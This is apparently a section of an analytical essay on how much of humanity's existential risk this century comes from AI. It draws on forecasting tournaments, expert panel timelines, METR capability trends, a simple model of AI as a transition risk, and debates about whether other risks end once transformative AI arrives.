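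The extinction shares are less reliable than the catastrophe shares. With pandemics included, the named causes add up to an 8% risk of global catastrophe by 2100, close to the 9.05% that the superforecasters gave for all causes. For extinction, the named causes add up to only 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. AI therefore accounts for 38% of the total extinction risk but 81% of the sum of the named causes. The gap between the sum and the total may come from dangers the forecasters weren't asked about. It may also come from the use of medians, because if each forecaster worries about a different danger, the median for each danger can be low while the median total is much higher.

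### Where experts and superforecasters disagreed

The AI experts thought AI was far more dangerous. Their median estimates for a global catastrophe caused by AI were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050, and 12% by 2100. For extinction caused by AI, they were 0.02%, 1.1%, and 3% by the same dates. The median expert estimates for all causes by 2100 were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, so AI accounts for about 60% of the catastrophe risk and 50% of the extinction risk. These shares are even rougher than the superforecasters' because the AI figures come from only about 30 AI experts, while the totals also include other experts.

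Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 35 times as high as the superforecasters' for 2030, but 7 times as high for 2050 and 6 times for 2100. Part of the disagreement seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous.

The two groups agreed much more closely on how AI compares with nuclear war. A reader of the institute's announcement quotes 0.55% as the experts' median for extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100. By the experts' estimates, then, AI is about five and a half times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The superforecasters' ratio is almost the same, although the experts' figures for both dangers are more than seven times as high.

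Months of debate changed few minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions and saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before. The experts were also a skewed sample, since about 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

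The institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. AI's share of existential risk depends far more on which group's forecasts are used than on whether they run to 2050 or 2100.

### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

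People may forecast low AI risk because they expect advanced AI to come late or because they expect it to be safe. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers tried to separate these reasons by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy just as deeply.

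| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The top row differs from the earlier figures because it includes only the people who answered this survey. Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate and tripled the experts'. The superforecasters still thought extinction by 2100 was very unlikely, so expecting AGI to arrive late cannot be the only reason for their low estimates.

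The two groups also seem to disagree about when the danger is greatest. The experts put six sevenths of the AI extinction risk up to 2200 in the years before 2100, which is about what we would expect if most of the danger came from the transition to advanced AI. The superforecasters put two thirds of it after 2100, at least 30 years after AGI arrives, so they apparently saw AI more as a state risk than a transition risk. If they are right, a forecast that stops at 2100 leaves out most of the danger from AI and could make AI's share look too small.

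The survey's wording weakens these conclusions. Hadshar and the institute present the answers as estimates of extinction caused by AI, but the question they quote asked for the probability of human extinction without naming a cause. Anyone who took it literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%, the same as their answer here.

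The superforecasters' medians are also hard to reconcile. If AGI by 2070 would bring a 1% risk from AI, an overall AI risk of 0.225% implies at most a 22.5% chance that AGI arrives by then. That is surprisingly low for a group that, according to Astral Codex Ten, mostly thought AGI likely by 2100.

### How participants would divide money and researchers

The organizers also asked participants, before and after the tournament, to divide resources among the dangers. In separate questions, participants divided an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was spending money on preventing catastrophes.

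Both groups gave AI the largest allocation on every question in both surveys, with one exception. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. AI also received its smallest percentage on the $50 billion question.

The superforecasters gave AI the largest share of any additional money even though they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a global catastrophe. Hadshar and the institute suggest that participants saw AI as underfunded at the time. An extra $10,000 adds to what others already spend, so a neglected danger can deserve more of it than a larger, well-funded one. The superforecasters may also have been thinking of extinction, for which they ranked AI as the most likely cause.

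### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts, counting each date separately, had known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend.

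Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Besides the Olympiad, the review covered AI scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (broad knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Across all four results, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

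The review found no evidence that the experts were also closer to the truth about AI risk. When the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on the risks up to 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it will be. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on some other subjects. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.6 million tonnes a year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

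The lack of a catastrophe so far does not show which group's forecasts are better either. If none happens by 2030, both groups will look right, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the AI experts gave it 99.65%.

The errors do affect when AI's share rises. Suppose the superforecasters were right about how dangerous AI is but expected the danger 20 years too late. Their 0.73% AI risk for 2050 would then apply to 2030, and AI's share of the risk of a global catastrophe up to 2030 would be 46% instead of 1%. The share up to 2100 would rise only from 24% to about 28%, because their forecast for the century already included most of the danger. AI's share would be lower for the century as a whole than for the years up to 2030.

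### Newer forecasts

Public forecasts rose soon after the tournament. Astral Codex Ten reports that between summer 2022 and summer 2023, Metaculus users raised their estimated chance of a global catastrophe from 30% to 38%, and of one caused by AI from 6% to 15%. By these figures, AI's share of the risk rose from 20% to 39%, while the risk from other causes stayed at about 23%. If the XPT superforecasters had raised their estimates by the same factors, those estimates would have been about 11% for all causes and 5% for AI. The institute went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and found that they mostly hadn't changed their minds.

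The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports newer estimates from the institute's 2026 panel of AI experts. Their median estimates for a global catastrophe caused by AI are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, compared with 0.35% and 5% from the XPT's AI experts. The newer estimates are lower even though AI advanced faster than forecasters expected. However, the two panels consist of different people, and the XPT recruited partly through organizations that work on existential risk.

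The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for 2030, 2050, and 2100 of 0.08%, 1%, and 2% in the panel's slow scenario, and 1%, 5%, and 10% in its rapid scenario. The overall estimates for 2030 and 2050 both lie about a quarter of the way from the slow figures to the rapid ones, so the experts seem to have given the rapid scenario only modest weight. *Introducing LEAP* reported earlier that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. This is a prediction of other people's answers, not a probability that the scenario comes true, and the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

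The panel estimated the risk from all causes only for the whole period to 2100, so calculating AI's share at earlier dates requires an assumption. The shares below assume that the risk from other causes, about 5% in the rapid world and 4.7% in the slow one, is spread evenly from mid-2026 to 2100.

| AI progress up to 2030 | AI's share up to 2030 | Up to 2050 | Up to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 22% | 39% | 30% |
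| Rapid | 77% | 75% | 67% |

In the rapid world, AI's share is highest over the shortest period, the opposite of the pattern in the XPT. The total risk from AI accumulates at about 0.2% a year until 2050 and at half that rate afterwards, while the other dangers are assumed to accumulate at a constant rate. In the slow world, AI's share rises until 2050 and then falls. Looking further ahead therefore raises AI's share only if most of the danger from AI comes after the shorter forecast ends.

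A new source may soon make such assumptions unnecessary. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophes every week. The forecasts cover total risk and AI-related risk, and how both would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Because the questions stay the same each week, the dashboard could show how AI's share changes over time as well as when forecasts look further ahead. However, the models have probably learned from the same published estimates that people argue about, so their forecasts are not fully independent evidence.

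## Why would AI's share rise as transformative AI gets closer?

The nearer transformative AI is, the less time there is for another catastrophe to happen first. A simple model shows how much this changes AI's share of existential risk, and when it makes almost no difference. The model is only an illustration and isn't taken from a published source. It treats AI as a pure transition risk, meaning that all the danger from AI comes at the moment transformative AI arrives.

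### A fixed arrival date

Let b be the background hazard rate, T the number of years until transformative AI arrives, and p the chance that its arrival causes an existential catastrophe. Persistence, f, is the fraction of the background hazard rate that remains after AI arrives. If f is 0, all other risks end at that point, and if f is 1, they continue unchanged. The horizon, H, is the number of years counted. A catastrophe within those years can happen in three ways.

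| Cause and time of the catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Another cause, before AI arrives | 1 − e^(−bT) |
| AI, on arrival | p·e^(−bT) |
| Another cause, after AI arrives | (1 − p)·e^(−bT)·(1 − e^(−fb(H − T))) |

The factor e^(−bT) is the chance that humanity survives until transformative AI arrives. The third row also has the factor 1 − p because humanity must survive the arrival itself. AI's share is the second row divided by the sum of all three.

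Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* supply the numbers. Ord put the risk from AI at 10% and the total at 1 in 6 over 100 years, which leaves a 5/6 chance of survival. Setting 0.9 × e^(−100b) equal to 5/6 gives a background hazard rate of about 0.077% a year. (Adding up Ord's separate rows instead gives about 0.091% a year, and lowers the shares below by one to four percentage points.)

Suppose that AI arrives in 50 years. The chance that another catastrophe comes first is 3.8%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% of the remaining 96.2%, or 9.6%. If all other risks then end, the total risk is 13.4% and AI's share is 72%. If they continue unchanged, they add another 3.3 percentage points in the second half of the century, which brings the total to 16.7% and lowers AI's share to 58%.

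| AI arrives in | Other causes before arrival | AI | AI's share if other risks end (f = 0) | If they halve (f = 0.5) | If they persist (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.8% | 9.9% | 93% | 72% | 60% |
| 25 years | 1.9% | 9.8% | 84% | 69% | 59% |
| 50 years | 3.8% | 9.6% | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| 80 years | 6.0% | 9.4% | 61% | 59% | 56% |

AI's arrival date greatly affects its share of the risk only if other risks end, or nearly end, when AI arrives. In that case, AI's share is 21 percentage points higher if AI arrives in 10 years instead of 50. If other risks persist, the difference is less than 2 points. With f = 1, humanity faces a full century of background risk whenever AI arrives, so the total stays at 16.7%.

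The absolute risk from AI hardly changes in either case, rising from 9.6% to 9.9%. With f = 0, total risk falls from 13.4% to 10.7%, while AI's share increases from 72% to 93%.

If other risks end when transformative AI arrives, AI's share depends on how large bT, the background risk before arrival, is compared with p, the risk from AI. Timing should therefore matter more to people who think AI is fairly safe. If p is 1% instead of 10%, AI's share is 20% when arrival is 50 years away and 56% when it is 10 years away. If p is 10%, the background risk is smaller than the AI risk even when arrival is 80 years away.

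All these shares cover the 100 years after the estimate is made. Fixing the end date gives different results. In the case where AI is 50 years away and other risks persist, AI's share of the risk over the century starts at 58%. After 40 years without a catastrophe, AI is 10 years away and 60 years of the original century remain. AI's share of the risk in those 60 years is 71%, because humanity has already lived through much of the background risk.

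### AI's share of each year's risk

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so forecasters have to spread the risk from AI over many years. Let g be the chance that it arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet. The risk from AI that year is about pg, the background risk is about b, and AI's share is pg/(pg + b).

When g is 0.1%, AI makes up 11% of the year's risk. The share passes one half when g exceeds b/p, which is 0.77% on Ord's figures. It reaches 87% when g is 5% and 96% when g is 20%. Someone can therefore think transformative AI is very unlikely to arrive next year and still believe AI makes up most of next year's existential risk.

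Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can be used to estimate how AI's share changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's panel's forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

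The median expert gave an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 60% by 2065, and the total reaches 80% by the end of 2099. The calculations below spread the probability evenly within each interval and treat the remaining 20% as the chance that transformative AI never arrives, although part of it is the chance of arrival after 2099.

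| Year | Chance of arrival that year, as seen from today | AI's share of the year's risk if other risks end | If they persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5% | 67% | 67% |
| 2045 | 1.8% | 77% | 71% |
| 2058 | 1.3% | 78% | 65% |
| 2080 | 0.6% | 71% | 45% |
| 2110 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this table, AI already makes up two thirds of the risk in 2027, although the chance of transformative AI arriving that year is only 1 in 65. The two columns diverge later in the century. If other risks end when transformative AI arrives, the background risk shrinks as it becomes more likely that it has already arrived, so AI's share stays high even when there is little chance that arrival is still to come. If other risks persist, AI's share begins to fall soon after the most likely arrival years.

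The zeros in the last row depend on treating AI as a pure transition risk. Suppose instead that powerful AI systems kept adding 0.05% a year to existential risk after their arrival, because each new generation brought some danger. AI's share of the risk in each later year would then be 39% if other risks persisted and 100% if they had ended, although in the second case the world would be safer than it is today.

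### When forecasters expect transformative AI

The panel gave its dates before a series of surprising results in the second half of 2026. Much of the new evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI model succeeds at in half of its attempts, which it calls the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

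The growth rate of AI models' time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, such an error would change when models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

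METR also studied how much AI speeds up AI research. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

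Some forecasters moved their dates sharply in response. One group that did was the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that during 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

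There are reasons to be careful with the November forecast. METR's report on Anthropic influenced it more than anything else did. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the report implied. The group then kept the model and selected the runs that matched the new estimate, though it was still unsure why the model had failed. However, several simpler extrapolations gave similar dates, between July 2027 and mid-2028.

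The expert panel's forecasts may instead be too slow. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same tendency across 18 months of forecasts. AI experts underestimated progress, though less than superforecasters and the public did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

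Metaculus users' forecasts fall between those of the panel and the AI Futures Project. As of February 2026, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020 their median forecast was 50 years away, though the 2026 dates were two years later than the ones they gave a year earlier. Their definition of AGI differs from the panel's. It requires skill with robots, but an AI system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

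Ord expects a longer wait and is much less certain about its length. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He points out that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. AI systems have mastered one benchmark after another, and each time there was more left to learn. Computing power has grown partly because companies spent more and diverted existing chip production to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely.

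The AI Futures Project shares the first of these doubts. Its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and begins to use other measures as well.

Ord's main worry is that the big gains have come in work whose answers a computer can check. In programming and mathematics, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in these two fields and warned that the speedup may not extend to others. METR's November tests offer some support for this warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs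 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of task length with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

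A constant 33-fold gap would delay transformative AI by only about five doublings, which take about a year and a half at METR's rate. But Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the 2027 and 2028 dates are much too early.

The panel's dates now look too late, because progress quickly outpaced its forecast for 2026. For transformative AI to arrive in 2027, AI would still have to improve as fast at choosing research directions as at writing code, and there is little public evidence for that. A reasonable forecast probably lies between the two, with a substantial chance of arrival after 2040.

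### How moving the forecast moves AI's share

When the arrival date is uncertain, the calculation applies the formulas to each possible date and averages the resulting risks, weighted by each date's probability. In futures where transformative AI never arrives, only background risk counts. The table covers the 100 years from the start of 2027 and keeps Ord's figures for p and b.

| Forecast | Risk from AI | AI's share if other risks end | If they persist |
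|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of arrival in 2027, otherwise the panel's dates | 8.9% | 85% | 57% |
| The panel's dates | 7.8% | 71% | 53% |
| The panel's dates, with the chance of no arrival raised from 20% to 50% | 4.9% | 51% | 41% |

The first row uses the middle of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range. Using that forecast instead of the panel's raises AI's share by 14 percentage points if other risks end, and by 4 if they persist. Ord's much wider spread of dates gives shares between those in the first two rows.

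Raising the chance that transformative AI does not arrive to 50% lowers AI's share by 12 points even if other risks persist, because it reduces AI risk without reducing any background risk. Disagreement about whether transformative AI is possible this century matters under any assumption about f, while disagreement about whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2060 may matter little.

These rows probably understate AI's share, because they double-count the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive. In *The Precipice*, Ord started from roughly even odds that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task would be developed within a century. His 10% already includes the futures without such AI, so the risk if it does arrive would be nearer 20%. With p at 20% and the panel's dates, AI's share is 83% if other risks end and 70% if they persist. This correction adds 12 points in the first case,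 slightly less than the 14 from adopting the much earlier dates, and 17 points in the second, far more than the 4 from the earlier dates.

In these forecasts, AI's share rises over time only if people also see signs that transformative AI is near. Each year that passes without its arrival rules out some early dates and makes later dates, and no arrival at all, more likely. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2065, the chance that it arrives before 2100 is only 50% on the panel's original figures. AI's share over the following 100 years is then 53%, down from 71% in 2027, assuming that p is back at 10% and other risks end at arrival.

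### If the danger or the background rate changes

So far p has been the same whatever the arrival date, but many people who want to slow AI down think p would fall with more preparation. When the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that delay "gives society more time to prepare". Suppose that p is 10% if AI arrives in 10 years but only 5% if it arrives in 50. With f = 0, AI's share is 93% for the early arrival and 56% for the late one. With f = 1, the shares are 60% and 40%.

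This weakens the earlier conclusion that timing matters greatly only if other risks end. In a world where other risks persist, moving the arrival from 50 years away to 10 raised AI's share by less than 2 percentage points when p was fixed. The same move raises it by 20 points if p falls from 10% to 5% as arrival gets later. This increase comes mainly from AI being more dangerous when it arrives early, and total risk is higher too.

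The background rate may also change. The formulas still work if the area under the background hazard curve up to the arrival of transformative AI replaces bT. Halving the rate halves this area, just as halving the wait does. With f = 0 and arrival in 50 years, halving the rate raises AI's share from 72% to 84%, and doubling it lowers the share to 56%. With arrival in 10 years, doubling the rate lowers the share only from 93% to 87%, because the extra risk has less time to build up. AI systems that exist before transformative AI could themselves raise the background rate by helping people make biological weapons.

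## Do other risks persist after transformative AI arrives?

In the arrival model, transformative AI that arrives in 10 years accounts for 93% of the next century's existential risk if other risks then end, and 60% if they continue unchanged. People who expect the other risks to end think transformative AI could bring what Ord calls existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Sceptics reply that powerful new technologies have so far added to the dangers humanity faces.

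### The case that they end

An aligned superintelligence (one whose goals agree with human values) might protect people from each of the other dangers. It could find and deflect asteroids, detect new pathogens, and design vaccines within days. It could also enforce peace between nuclear powers, or help people settle other planets so that no single disaster could reach everyone.

This argument needs four premises. The AI system has to be aligned, since otherwise it is itself a danger. It has to be capable enough to defeat every serious threat, including those nobody has thought of. People have to use it widely, because a system that one company uses only to write software will not stop a pandemic. Governments have to accept the protection, which might mean inspectors in every biology laboratory and limits on their own weapons.

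The alignment premise is a weaker assumption than it looks, because background risk after AI's arrival matters only in futures where humanity survives the arrival, and in most of those the AI is probably aligned or at least under control. Suppose alignment holds in all of these futures, and each of the other three premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it. All three then hold in 51% of these futures. If other risks end in that 51% and persist in the rest, AI's share of the next century's risk is 73%.

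Even technology for deflecting asteroids reduces the risk of an impact only if someone controls how people use it. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, points out that people could use the technology for mining or as a weapon, which could make an impact more likely.

Enforcing peace with AI has a similar problem. An AI system strong enough to prevent every war could also keep a dictatorship in power forever, which would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Using AI to end other risks could therefore add to the risk from AI.

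### Thorstad's objection

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that existential risk is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority depends on this hypothesis, and that its defenders have given it little support.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. The cut prevents more when the risk is higher, but humanity also has a shorter expected future to save, only four more centuries if the risk is 20% a century.

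The time of perils hypothesis greatly changes this result. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, the same cut is worth about 16 centuries of human life. (Thorstad writes 160, but the formula and table give 16.) If the later risk is 1%, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is again worth a tenth of a century, because humanity is very unlikely to reach the safe period.

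Thorstad also argues that high risk today is no reason to expect low risk later. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technologies with great destructive power. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain how humanity will learn to manage these technologies.

One proposed explanation is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and considers what greater unity between countries could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's population already has a twentieth of humanity's stake in survival, so acting for everyone would make existential risk at most 20 times as important to it. Thorstad thinks that change would not reduce risk nearly enough.

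Settling space, another proposal, would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural hazards are a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate. A small colony on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligent system that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but building them would take millennia.

The 2022 paper calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", while the later version, *High risk, low reward*, says only that it is not well supported. Both versions mention in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils but leave that argument aside, so Thorstad has not refuted the case that AI would end other risks. The general objection still applies, though, because AI would have to improve people's control over dangerous technologies more than it increases the dangers.

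*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. Surviving that long requires extinction risk to be very low for nearly all of that time. If Beckstead is right, we should give some weight both to risk falling that low and to it staying higher.

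### Risk per century and risk per transition

Thorstad measures risk per century, which suits dangers such as asteroids. For a danger that comes once, at an unknown date, measuring the risk of the transition can be clearer.

Suppose the only danger is a single transition that carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and did not happen in the past century. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of an event with little history, gives the transition a 1 in 3 chance of happening in the coming century. If it doesn't happen then, its chance in the following century is 1 in 4, and so on. Seen from today, the risk of catastrophe is about 17% in the coming century, 8% in the next, and just under 1% in the tenth.

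The forecast risk falls so gradually that nobody could tell from it which century the time of perils ends in. But the danger disappears completely after the transition, and humanity has an even chance of an indefinitely long future. A forecast of substantial risk over the next few centuries may therefore reflect uncertainty about when a transition will happen, even if very little danger will remain afterward.

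The weakness of this approach is that a transition can leave a lasting danger behind. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, and the risk of nuclear war has lasted about 80 years. Humanity might also get through the arrival of AI and settle at a risk of 1% a century, and it would then survive about 100 centuries on average. As Thorstad argues, a much longer future depends on reaching a very low level of risk. Measuring risk per transition makes such a low level easier to describe, but it gives no reason to expect it.

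### How wealth could make risk rise and then fall

Economic growth may provide a reason to believe the time of perils hypothesis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that earlier writers mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence, and they offer a model in which it could be true.

In any such model, a catastrophe can be avoided forever only if risk falls fast enough to keep the area under the hazard curve finite. If the risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century, the risk over all time is about 2%. If it instead falls from 1% to 1/2 of 1% in the second century, 1/3 of 1% in the third, and so on, the area grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

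In the December 2024 version of the model, A is the level of technology, which also sets the highest possible consumption. People consume a fraction x of this amount and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

h = kA^α x^β

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the hazard rate if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so people can lower the hazard rate by keeping their consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety.

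A planner chooses x to make people as well off as possible over time. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so x stays at 1 and risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. The planner then gives up a growing fraction of consumption for safety, and risk begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

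Whether humanity can survive forever in the model depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, doubling people's consumption more than halves the value of a little more consumption, and the hazard rate falls fast enough for the total area under its curve to be finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the second example above, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

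The paper's main example has α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and technology growth g of 2% a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding a man-made existential catastrophe forever. In the long run, the hazard rate falls at a rate of

g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) = 0.4% a year

At that rate, it takes about 173 years to halve. If transformative AI raised technology growth to 20% a year, it would halve every 17 years under the same formula. Economic growth could therefore end other risks soon after AI arrives, but only if safety policy kept up with such rapid change.

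### The effect of faster growth

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner express their result as the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". If growth is below that rate, speeding it up makes people richer and safer.

The reason is clearest for state risk. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period and brings forward heavy spending on safety, while stopping progress would leave humanity permanently exposed to existing dangers. The 2024 version gives the example of sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

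A faster pace of new experiments leaves total transition risk unchanged only if the hazard rate rises in proportion. If doubling the pace quadruples the hazard rate, total risk doubles. If doubling the pace less than doubles the hazard rate, total risk falls.

Safety measures can make a faster pace less dangerous if one measure covers many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is testing wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which protects against every biology laboratory. Protective equipment doesn't have this advantage, because each laboratory needs its own.

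According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest growth rate in the 2025 version stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. This means that stopping growth forever isn't the safest option, but it doesn't show that the world should grow faster, because the safest rate could still be well below the current one. 2PM nonetheless takes the result as a general argument for speed.

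*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion on the EA Forum, raises the possibility that the argument fails if the peak in risk from advanced AI is high enough. A commenter compares humanity to someone at the foot of a mountain of risk, with safety on the other side. People might also be able to lower the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth. The commenter thinks most people who worry about existential risk are trying to do this.

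### Why governments may not act like the planner

The model's weakest assumption is that someone chooses safety policy for the whole world. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected when this assumption appeared in an earlier draft. A commenter quoted his objection under the post that introduced the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019).

If countries made decisions about global risks jointly, Shulman argued, there would be no nuclear arsenals, and governments would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop Covid. But even the largest country suffers only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Governments may also build dangerous technology because they fear that a rival will build it first and conquer them, a fear that growing richer does not remove.

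The objection still applies to the newer versions, which also rely on a planner. The 2024 version acknowledges that bad enough policy could reverse its conclusions. In its example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Humanity may then survive forever if technology grows slowly, but a catastrophe becomes certain if it grows fast enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic study of AI and existential risk, likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk.

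Shulman's objection also weakens the case that aligned AI would end other risks. Competing governments might use their own aligned systems to gain a military advantage and refuse to let a rival's system inspect their laboratories or weapons.

### How far other risks would have to fall

AI's share of the next century's risk can be high even if other risks never fall to the very low level that a long future requires. The table uses the arrival model's figures for Ord's estimates, with AI arriving in 10 years.

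| Background risk after AI arrives | AI's share, next 100 years | AI's share, whole future |
|---|---|---|
| Ends immediately | 93% | 93% |
| Drops to 1% a century and stays there | 86% | 10% |
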